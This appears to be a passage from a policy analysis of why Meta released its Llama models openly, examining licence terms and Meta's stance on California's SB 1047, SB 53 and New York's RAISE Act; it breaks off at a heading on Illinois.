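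Zuckerberg gave his most detailed account on 1 February 2024, when he acknowledged that some people wondered how Meta benefited from giving away the results of so much research and computing. He said the "strategic benefits" were that outside scrutiny makes open software safer and cheaper to run, that an industry standard makes it easier for Meta to use other people's innovations in its products, and that open systems help Meta recruit researchers, who like working on them (Meta, 2024). He also said Meta would lose little by sharing its models because it would keep its "specific product implementations" proprietary, it had data that nobody else had, and other open models would be available anyway.

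If good free models would exist without Llama, as the remark about other open models implies, Meta gives up little by publishing it. But Llama would then also do less to spread power than the essay suggests, since people could get a free model elsewhere.

Zuckerberg made similar arguments on later calls with investors. In April 2024 he said he expected outside contributions to improve Llama further (Meta, 2024). In July, a week after the essay, he said that access to the leading models would let Meta build "the best social and advertising experiences" (quoted in Computer Weekly). By January 2025 he was also praising the new Trump administration for putting American technology first.

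The benefits Zuckerberg listed in February 2024 did not include spreading power or depriving OpenAI of revenue. Both omissions are weak evidence about his motives. An executive who cared about the concentration of power might still leave it out because shareholders ask about returns, and one who hoped to drive down his competitors' prices would have good legal reasons not to say so on a recorded call. Still, the list fits a strategy of gaining cheaper complements and free improvements better than a plan to hurt rivals. In the same remarks, Zuckerberg also said that Meta believed in open source "deeply", and he counted safety among the benefits.

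### Yann LeCun's case for openness

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist during these years and its best-known advocate of open research. His argument was more political than Zuckerberg's. He expected AI assistants to become the main way people get information, and he thought it would be dangerous for a few companies on the American West Coast to control them all. He argued that open models would let people elsewhere build assistants that spoke their languages and reflected their values. He compared the need for varied assistants to the need for a varied press.

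He also thought fears of catastrophe were premature, because language models understand little about the physical world and plan badly. When California's legislature took up SB 1047 in 2024, he argued publicly that the law should regulate uses of AI, not research and development. He thought the bill rested on an illusion about existential risk.

LeCun's reasoning does not depend on open weights. If the danger is imaginary, requiring companies to guard against it wastes OpenAI's time as much as Meta's. Someone with his views could sincerely oppose a bill that exempted open models, and an observer might mistake this for the usual corporate dislike of legal duties. This makes it harder to confirm, at least for Meta's researchers, that the burden of compliance motivated their opposition. Zuckerberg, who decided what to release, took the risks somewhat more seriously in his essay than LeCun did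 in public.

In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to build world models, systems that learn how physical environments behave. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so his departure is not good evidence of a quarrel over openness. Still, Meta lost a prominent defender of open research a few months before it released its first closed flagship model.

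### The limit of 700 million users

Meta's licences are better evidence of its motives than essays are, because its lawyers had to decide exactly who could do what. The clause that attracted most attention first appeared in the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* and remained in the Llama 4 licence, which is posted on the download page for Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*. It requires any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before a version's release to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". Users are counted only once for each version, so a start-up that later grows past the limit can keep using the version it has. The limit also doesn't apply to a company that buys a finished product with Llama inside it.

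When Llama 2 came out, Fortune (2023) described the license clause requiring very large companies to get Meta's permission as a move to lock out rivals, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The clause has no clear safety purpose, since a company with a billion users is no more likely to build a weapon than a small one. Meta's right to choose which giant companies get access also makes the clause hard to defend as a way to spread power. If that were the aim, one would expect a ban on all of them, since they can afford their own models and don't need Meta's.

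Zuckerberg gave another reason on the earnings call that followed the release of Llama 2. He said that if companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google were going to resell the model through their cloud services, Meta ought to get some of the revenue. All three now host Llama, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, so the clause made the largest companies negotiate but did not keep them out. Both uses of the clause fit the complement explanation. It lowers *R* in the earlier formula, the advantage that a release gives rivals, and brings in a little money.

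A copyright case revealed more about that money. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta tried and failed to license books from publishers, then downloaded books from online "shadow libraries" to train Llama, and authors sued. In a filing that became public in March 2025, their lawyers stated that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" of companies that host Llama. *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) compares this with the claim about not selling access in Zuckerberg's essay. The documents do not identify the hosts that pay, according to The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*.

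The filing makes Zuckerberg's sentence about the business model look carefully worded, though it doesn't show that he lied. The hosts were selling access and Meta took a share, which he had told investors he wanted a year before the essay. The licence is royalty-free, so a small host didn't have to pay Meta. Any payments presumably came from companies above the limit, or from hosts that wanted extras such as technical help. Nobody has published the sums, but they are unlikely to be a large part of Meta's revenue, almost all of which comes from advertising.

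In April 2025, Meta moved closer to selling access directly. At its first conference for Llama developers, it previewed a service that would let them use the models on Meta's servers, as Huang reported in *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?* (2025). The service's terms originally included the 700-million limit too, although a company that sells access by the token has little reason to turn away its biggest potential customers. Meta dropped the limit in July 2026, according to *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

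### Training other models on Llama's output

The Llama 2 licence also prohibited using the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. Without this rule, a competitor could train its own model on Llama's answers to millions of questions. The ban fits the complement explanation but is hard to reconcile with the view that Meta released Llama purely to help others build AI.

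In July 2024, Meta relaxed its rule against training other models on Llama's output. From Llama 3.1 onwards, developers may do so if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name when they distribute it. This applies even if the new model contains none of Meta's weights. In Meta's own example, a developer who uses Llama 3.1 405B only to write some of a new model's training data must still give that model a name like "Llama Xxxx". Products that contain Llama must display "Built with Llama", and under the licence any goodwill from the use of the name belongs to Meta.

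Meta gave up some protection against competitors by letting others train their own models on the output of its largest one, as a believer in openness would. The required Llama names are mostly advertising, although they also tell users where a model came from. A company that wants Llama to become the industry standard also has good reason to combine this permission with the naming requirement, so the new rule fits the belief and complement explanations about equally well.

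### Forbidden uses and the words "open source"

Each licence comes with an acceptable use policy. The Llama 2 policy prohibits weapons development, military uses, malware, fraud and the operation of critical infrastructure, among many other things. Meta explains in its FAQ that the infrastructure rule would bar an electric company from using Llama to help manage a city's power grid.

These limits concern safety, as the belief explanation predicts. But Meta says it cannot see what people type into a copy they run themselves, so it would rarely know when somebody broke the rules. The policy probably does more to show that Meta forbade a misuse than to prevent one. The rest of the licence has a similar purpose. Meta supplies the models without any warranty, disclaims liability for lost profits and indirect damages, and requires users to cover claims that third parties bring against it over their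 use of Llama. Most software licences, including fully open ones, have disclaimers, but the usual open-source licences do not require ordinary users to cover claims against the publisher. The burden explanation predicts such terms, though a cautious lawyer would recommend many of them to any company.

In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objected to both the user limit and the forbidden uses, because an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. It rejected limits on use because nobody can know in advance where a technology will be valuable. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy excludes work on controlled substances and infrastructure that might do a lot of good. The Open Source Initiative also argued that even a rule to follow the law causes trouble when laws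 conflict or are unjust.

The organisation did not dispute that Meta could restrict competitors, but asked it to stop calling the result open source. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own open models, took much the same view in a post that The Decoder reproduced in *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. EleutherAI welcomed Llama 2's licence as Meta's most permissive so far, but accused the company of spreading misinformation about it.

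Meta kept calling Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a later post about the Llama 3 family, accused Meta of "open washing" and asked supporters to press Zuckerberg and LeCun for a new licence. The label has value for Meta beyond publicity, because the EU AI Act regulates open-source models more lightly in some respects. Meta is more careful when it treats the question as a legal one. In its FAQ, under the question of whether Llama models are open source, it says they come under a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse.

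### The limit for developers in the EU

Meta added an exclusion for the European Union with Llama 3.2, its first release to include models that accept images as well as text. People who live in the EU, and companies with their principal place of business there, receive no rights to the multimodal models. Meta put the exclusion in the use policy rather than the main text of the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which still describes the grant as worldwide. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats it. The Open Source Initiative complained that Meta had excluded Europeans "without explanation". That slightly overstates the exclusion, which does not cover text-only models or people who only use a finished product. But both Llama 4 models that Meta published are multimodal, so European developers could not use either.

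An American company may build a product on these models, have staff in its European offices work on it, and sell it to customers in the EU, but a French company may not build the same product. Safety cannot explain Meta's restriction, because the risk to Europeans is the same in both cases and the only difference is where the licensee is legally based.

Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. It may have been thinking of privacy law, since it trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. A sincere believer in openness could accept the exclusion to keep releasing models everywhere else. Even so, this is the clause that best fits the burden explanation, because Meta responded to legal risk in Europe by being less open. According to the OSAI Index, Meta didn't offer its hosted Llama service in the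 EU either, so its caution there wasn't limited to rules that might make publishing weights difficult.

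## Meta's objections to California's SB 1047

Meta publicly opposed a state AI bill for the first time in June 2024, as Korte and Gardiner reported in *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill, SB 1047, that February. Its outside sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose head, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, estimated an 80% chance that powerful AI would come to threaten humanity's existence. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

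### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to "covered models". The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, defined these as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. A state agency could change the operations threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold. According to Understanding AI, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024, and Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model. The bill would therefore have affected none of the models Meta had published, only larger ones it might build later.

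The duties all concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, which is close to the search-engine test in Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay.

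SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run, the safeguards it would use and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat its tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

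Developers' later duties included a yearly outside audit starting in 2026, an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and a report on any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it.

Only the state's attorney general could sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June version, puts the maximum fine at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations, or $10 million and then $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. The attorney general could also seek damages for people harmed and an order to delete the model's weights, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Damages were the larger risk for a company of Meta's size, since the threshold for some critical harms was $500 million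 in damage.

### Why published weights made compliance harder

SB 1047's shutdown clause was a problem for Meta because the company can't shut down copies of its models that other people have downloaded. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, published in May 2024, the AI Alliance interpreted the clause as covering a model and all its derivatives, and asked how anyone could shut these down once a third party had the weights. Under that interpretation, a publisher of open weights couldn't have complied.

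A company with a closed model can reduce its legal exposure after release as it learns about faults and misuse, but Meta can't do this for a model it has already published. If someone finds a way to get dangerous help from the model two years later, Meta would have to rely on a court accepting that its precautions were reasonable at release. The tracing requirement would also have been difficult to meet, because someone running a private copy doesn't have to keep logs and may be able to remove any identifying mark.

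Responsibility for derivative models was the hardest part of the bill for Meta. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from derivatives as well as from its own model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four-fifths of what Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who did it would have had no duties under the bill, and Meta would have remained the only developer.

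An early version of the bill counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after experts had modified the model, because testing only the original model would miss what fine-tuning could add. If a few hours of fine-tuning can make a safe model dangerous, then publishing the weights gives people most of what they need to make the dangerous one. The AI Alliance objected that the requirement would be nearly impossible to meet, since fine-tuning could add almost anything to a model. That was probably an exaggeration, because some abilities are much harder to add than others, but nobody in 2024 could reliably predict what outsiders could get out of a given model.

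### Sherman's letter and Wiener's replies

Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, set out the company's objections in a five-page letter to Wiener on 25 June 2024, which Newsom's staff and key lawmakers also received. Until then, Korte and Gardiner wrote, companies such as Meta and Google had mostly let trade groups like TechNet and the Chamber of Progress speak for them. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) quotes Sherman's one-sentence summary of his case, which was that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open models that small firms rely on, depend on standards that didn't exist and fragment regulation.

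Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said industry and governments were still working out which tests to use. Wiener replied that the large developers had already promised the White House that they would develop AI safely. He told the San Francisco Chronicle, in a report GovTech reprinted as *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, that the bill only made them carry out tests they had publicly promised.

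Wiener was right that the companies already ran safety tests. Zuckerberg wrote a month later that Meta tested each model for the ability to cause serious harm. But a company that tests voluntarily decides what counts as a pass. The June version called for developers to identify specific tests that would be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" about a model and its derivatives, and a court might disagree with their choice after a disaster. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had no model to sell, shared Sherman's concern, and in August they described the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed for SB 1047 as "significantly underdeveloped". This difficulty would have affected OpenAI as well as Meta, though a mistaken test result matters more for a model that its developer can't recall.

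Sherman's complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" was more specific to Meta. He argued that the legal risk would discourage companies from publishing their models and leave only a handful on the market. Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". In an open letter on 1 July to the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, he rejected as false the claim that it would effectively do so (Wiener, 2024). No clause banned open sourcing, but legal risk alone can lead a company to stop publishing, and according to Understanding AI, Meta's lawyers would probably advise against releasing a covered model. Some supporters accepted that outcome. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that any release the bill prevented should not go ahead.

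The Chronicle quoted Sherman as saying the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers", because they might be held responsible for how others used their technology. Wiener called the liability "extremely narrow". He said developers would probably face lawsuits over such disasters anyway, and that he had already amended the bill to clarify when someone else's changes would relieve the original developer of responsibility. Both sides compared models to cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, said a carmaker is liable when its seat belts fail, and thought Meta was trying to avoid spending more time and money on testing. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz said the bill was more like blaming the manufacturer for accidents in cars that drivers had modified.

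Midha's comparison works better for derivative models, but it leaves out how predictable the modification is. It seems fair to ask a developer to plan for people removing its model's refusals, but less fair to hold it responsible for a use no competent tester would have anticipated. The dispute was largely over whether a court could distinguish these two cases.

Sherman also wrote that the bill would undermine the ability of start-ups and small businesses to compete. Wiener replied that it didn't cover start-ups, and the $100 million threshold supports him, since almost no start-up spends that much on training a model. Sherman's stronger point was that start-ups build on models that others give away, and would lose the next Llama if Meta decided not to publish it. This is the open-source objection applied to the firms that use the models. Small firms had little to fear from SB 1047 if Meta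 would have published its models anyway.

His remaining objections had little to do with open weights. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes Meta's warning that SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation in California". It also quotes Google, which kept its best models closed, warning that the bill would make the state one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta also said companies would leave California. Wiener pointed out that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, and that companies had made the same threat over California's 2018 privacy law and stayed. He responded to the concern about fragmented regulation by saying he had no confidence in the federal government to act.

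SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported dangerous models to the attorney general or labor commissioner, even if no law had been broken. The Markup found that Meta, Google and Microsoft largely ignored this provision in their lengthy letters about the bill. Meta's silence is only weak evidence against the burden explanation. A company that disliked every legal duty might have objected, but few companies want to be seen opposing protection for people who report a danger.

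### What the amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. He had made some of the most important changes before Sherman wrote. The version the Senate passed in May also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As methods improved, this test would have covered cheaper and cheaper models. Wiener removed it in June and added the $100 million threshold. He also deleted a "limited duty exemption" for less dangerous models, which the AI Alliance had considered unusable.

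He limited the shutdown requirement in two steps. The June version covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it did not add that condition to "a covered model". The committee's analysts still read the requirement as applying only to models that developers controlled, and wrote that open models wouldn't contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text extended the condition to covered models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document that favours the bill, confirms that a developer would have had no duty to shut down copies in other people's hands. This fully resolved the legal objection, but it also meant that an emergency shutdown at Meta would have left every downloaded copy running.

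Wiener made his last major concessions on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that he had dropped the penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard for developers and abandoned a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Developers would still have had to describe their safety practices in public statements, but SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that they would no longer face criminal liability over them.

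The new standard required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" about an outcome, so a developer would be judged on whether it had behaved as a careful developer would. Courts deciding what care requires often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data cost $20 million and reduced the chance of a $500 million disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected saving would be $5 million, and a developer could reasonably decide against it. If the filtering reduced the chance from 12% to 2%, the expected saving would be $50 million, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. Nobody could have estimated these probabilities well in 2024, but Meta could at least have argued about costs and benefits. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the new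 standard didn't require anyone to prove a model safe or prevent every harm.

The change helped open developers less than closed ones. The bill still had a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban took derivatives into account. If the risk came from people removing a model's refusals, and no known safeguard could prevent that, Meta might have done careful testing and found that it couldn't release the model.

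The August changes also introduced a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which was not in the definition that the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described in July. Anyone who spent less than that on altering a covered model would have had no duties as a developer. But the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations remained, and that much computing cost about $30 million at mid-2024 prices, so the $10 million threshold would have made a difference only after prices fell by two-thirds. It would have protected small firms in the long run, but it would not have helped Meta, which would still have been responsible for the original model.

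This amendment was oddly worded. In the final text, the clause on fine-tuned copies includes those made with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy altered for $500, which is what a person removing a model's refusals would produce. The unsigned summary treats any modified version as a derivative, which was probably the intention. The developer also had to test for the effects of later modifications, however cheap. A company deciding whether to publish a model would have been unwise to rely on the gap.

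Wiener's amendments kept some new oversight. They gave the Division's remaining work to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that would have included one member from the open-source community. The board would have had to approve the agency's rules on audits and on which models the law covered.

### Meta's position up to the veto

Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, met the Los Angeles Times' editorial board about a week before the August amendments. He said Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but was still worried about innovation, "particularly on open source innovation". He called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". When Wiener published the amendments, Meta declined to discuss them.

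In July, Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, Pluribus News reported. Anthropic sold access to closed models, so it had much less to fear from the rules on derivatives. But Google and OpenAI mostly did the same, so a closed business model wasn't enough to secure a company's support.

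Other opponents asked for a veto. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and argued instead for punishing people who misuse AI. The copy in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists eight signatories, including the Chamber of Progress but not Meta. Yann LeCun made much the same case in public, though Zuckerberg's essay had taken the risks more seriously.

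The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched, also supported a veto. In a second statement, its members said that their concerns from May remained, particularly the burdens on open-source development. By then Wiener had fixed the shutdown clause and removed the exemption they had criticized, but they could still fairly complain about derivatives. Their May statement also casts doubt on McKinley's remark that the bill was hard to fix. In it, they suggested three changes in case the legislature kept the bill's structure: a workable exemption, duties limited to what developers control, and specific exceptions for open source. Meta could have campaigned publicly for the second change after August, but there is no sign that it did.

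Lobbying disclosures do little to fill this gap. California required companies to report which bills they lobbied on and their total lobbying spending, but not their position on each bill or how much they spent on it. A filing that listed SB 1047 would therefore show that Meta lobbied on the bill, but not what changes, if any, it requested in private.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, but objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and size. He said this could miss a smaller model in a dangerous setting while giving the public a false sense of security. His objection is closer to the AI Alliance's request to regulate applications than to anything reporters quoted from Sherman's letter. Newsom had also voiced concern about over-regulating AI in May, before Meta commented publicly on the bill,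 and eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to veto it, so the veto does not prove that Meta persuaded him.

| Meta's objection | Did an amendment meet it? | Which explanation predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed safety benchmarks | Partly. Developers could choose a testing procedure with reasonable care, but no agreed benchmarks existed | Burden |
| Unrealistic duties on open-source providers | Partly. The shutdown duty stopped at copies the developer controlled, but derivatives still counted | Belief and complement |
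| Liability for other people's misuse | Partly. Reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance, but damages remained possible | All three |
| Harm to small firms | Yes for firms that fine-tune models, but not for those that would lose access to new free ones | Belief and complement |
| Fragmented regulation and lost innovation | No. Only a federal law could have prevented different state rules | Burden |

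### Defenders of openness without Meta's business

On 8 August 2024, a week before the last major amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener their own letter about SB 1047. None of the three had an advertising business like Meta's to support with free models. They weren't natural allies of Meta either, and EleutherAI had accused the company of spreading misinformation by calling Llama 2 open source. Hugging Face did have a commercial interest, because its business depends on developers sharing models.

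Mozilla (2024) and its co-signatories agreed with much of what Sherman had written. They thought the bill would harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open models, and that developers would find it difficult or impossible to certify that derivatives were safe. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will write a ransom note with it. The comparison is weak because SB 1047 ignored harms to which the model added little, and a word processor doesn't give a kidnapper any new ability. But their point about certifying derivatives doesn't depend on the comparison.

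Their letter differed from Meta's mainly in its requests to Wiener. They asked him to define "reasonable assurance", reconsider the requirement for specific tests, set clear rules for updating the thresholds and broaden the definition of open source. They praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and described themselves as "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". A week later, Wiener replaced the reasonable assurance standard and softened the testing requirement. Reporters quoted no comparable requests from Sherman's five-page letter, though it may have contained some.

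In their letter, the three groups asked, among other things, for the legal definition of open source to include models released with some legal or technical limits. This would have suited Meta, because the definition would probably have covered Llama. EleutherAI could object to Meta's use of the label and still want the law to protect the models, so it shouldn't be assumed that every group whose position helps Meta shares its motives.

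### Which motives the case can separate

Meta probably did not invent the open-source problem to disguise a dislike of regulation, since the Mozilla letter shows that people with different interests found the same problem in the same clauses. House Science Committee Democrats also raised it with Wiener on 7 August, in a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose. The most serious part of the problem, responsibility for derivatives, was still in the bill when it reached Newsom, so Meta could reject the amended bill without contradicting its earlier arguments.

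There is also reasonable evidence that Meta had objections unrelated to openness. Its warnings about innovation and fragmented rules would have applied even to a law that exempted open models, and Google made much the same complaint about innovation. It is less clear which burden worried Meta most. A written protocol and a yearly audit would have cost very little compared with training a covered model, so possible damages after a disaster and the precedent for other states were more plausible reasons for a company of Meta's size to oppose the bill.

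Meta's opposition to SB 1047 provides almost no evidence for choosing between the belief explanation and the complement explanation. A minor clause in the June version, which might have helped, required developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices and barred them from using anticompetitive terms. This would have restricted OpenAI's business much more than free downloads of Llama, so a company mainly interested in weakening its rivals had some reason to welcome it. Reporters quoted nothing from Meta about the clause, but Meta had little to gain from praising a small part of a bill it wanted to defeat.

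An amendment limiting every duty to copies the developer controlled would have been a more useful test of Meta's motives. If Meta had accepted it, the bill's burden would have been a much weaker explanation for the company's opposition, whereas continued opposition would have made it hard to accept Meta's arguments about open models as its main reason. Wiener never offered that amendment, perhaps because it would have let a developer escape responsibility for a dangerous model by publishing it. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to study rules for frontier models, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year.

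## Meta's response to later rules for frontier developers

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier models. These laws mainly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. They leave out the SB 1047 duties that would have been hardest for a company publishing weights to meet. If Meta opposed SB 1047 to protect open models, it had much less reason to oppose these laws.

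### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model helps kill or injure dozens of people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), they must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) explains that companies choose their own methods but must then follow them.

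A developer that publishes weights would do most of this work before release. Meta would have to write a framework it could follow, so it would be unwise to promise to monitor every user, because it can't monitor copies on other people's machines. After release, the reporting duty may be lighter for Meta than for OpenAI. The 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that runs a model on its own servers can discover incidents in its logs, while Meta would usually have to learn of them from others.

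The bill changed considerably before it reached Newsom. An early version contained only whistleblower protection and plans for a public computing cluster, and the Senate committee that considered it received no opposition from Meta or anyone else. Wiener later added the safety duties, including outside audits starting in 2030, and then dropped the audits. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, he also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million; Meta's revenue that year was about $1 million every three minutes.

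Meta did not publicly oppose the final bill, according to a Politico report copied in meetrajeshwar's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). After Newsom signed it, Meta spokesman Christopher Sgro said the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction". He added that Meta wanted to keep working with California lawmakers on rules that protect consumers and encourage innovation.

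KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* took this as a sign that more developers had come to support Wiener. That seems generous, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the legislature was still considering it, whereas Meta praised it too late to help the bill and gave up nothing by doing so. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* notes that Meta welcomed the law but had not openly championed it.

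Meta may have lobbied on the bill despite its public silence. Politico described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies including Meta. San Francisco Public Press reports that technology industry lobbyists complained to Wiener about early drafts. Wiener's office did not respond to the newsroom's request for documents about those contacts, and legislative officials declined to release them. It is unclear whether Meta asked for any of the late changes.

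The Assembly analysis lists two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents of the bill, and three others as opposed unless Wiener amended it. Their positions are poor evidence of Meta's, because a trade group represents many companies and often takes the position of its most worried members.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It had no "kill switch" requirement, as National Law Review pointed out, but it barred developers from deploying a model in New York if the model posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. This would have caused Meta much the same problem as the release ban in SB 1047. OpenAI could comply by refusing to serve customers in New York, but Meta can't keep a downloadable file out of one state, so it could hardly release a model anywhere if it couldn't release it in New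 York. Meta could exclude New Yorkers in the licence, as it excluded European developers from some Llama models, but a licence doesn't stop people from copying a file.

Governor Kathy Hochul then rewrote the bill. People who had seen her draft told reporters that she had crossed out the original and substituted text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. It takes effect in January 2027. Between them, DWT, Phillips-Robins and Singer, and San Francisco Public Press record these changes:

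| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Test of a developer's size | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incidents to report | Events that raise the risk of severe harm | Mostly events that have already done harm | Mostly events that have already done harm |
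| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

Hochul's signing memo, which DWT reproduces, includes a concession on derivative models. If someone unaffiliated with the original developer has modified a model, the developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required Meta to take reasonable care in advance to prevent critical harm from derivatives.

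Dropping the release ban helped open-weight developers most, but other parts of the rewrite helped closed developers at least as much as open ones. The original bill required a company to report any theft of a model's weights. San Francisco Public Press explains that the amended bill requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Public weights don't need to be stolen, so the change benefits companies that keep their weights secret, and it benefits Meta only for models it has not released.

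Meta took an interest in RAISE. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like it. The spending doesn't show what Meta asked for. San Francisco Public Press's long account of the campaign to weaken RAISE names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several industry groups but gives no position for Meta.

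Two groups with ties to Meta opposed RAISE. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Meta and Google, urged Hochul to veto it. The AI Alliance argued that the bill would limit the supply of American models and discourage research. Meta may have agreed with both groups, but some other members of each have different interests. Google keeps its best models closed, so Tech:NYC's veto request would not show a concern about open weights even if Meta fully supported it.

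### Illinois' SB 315 and outside audits

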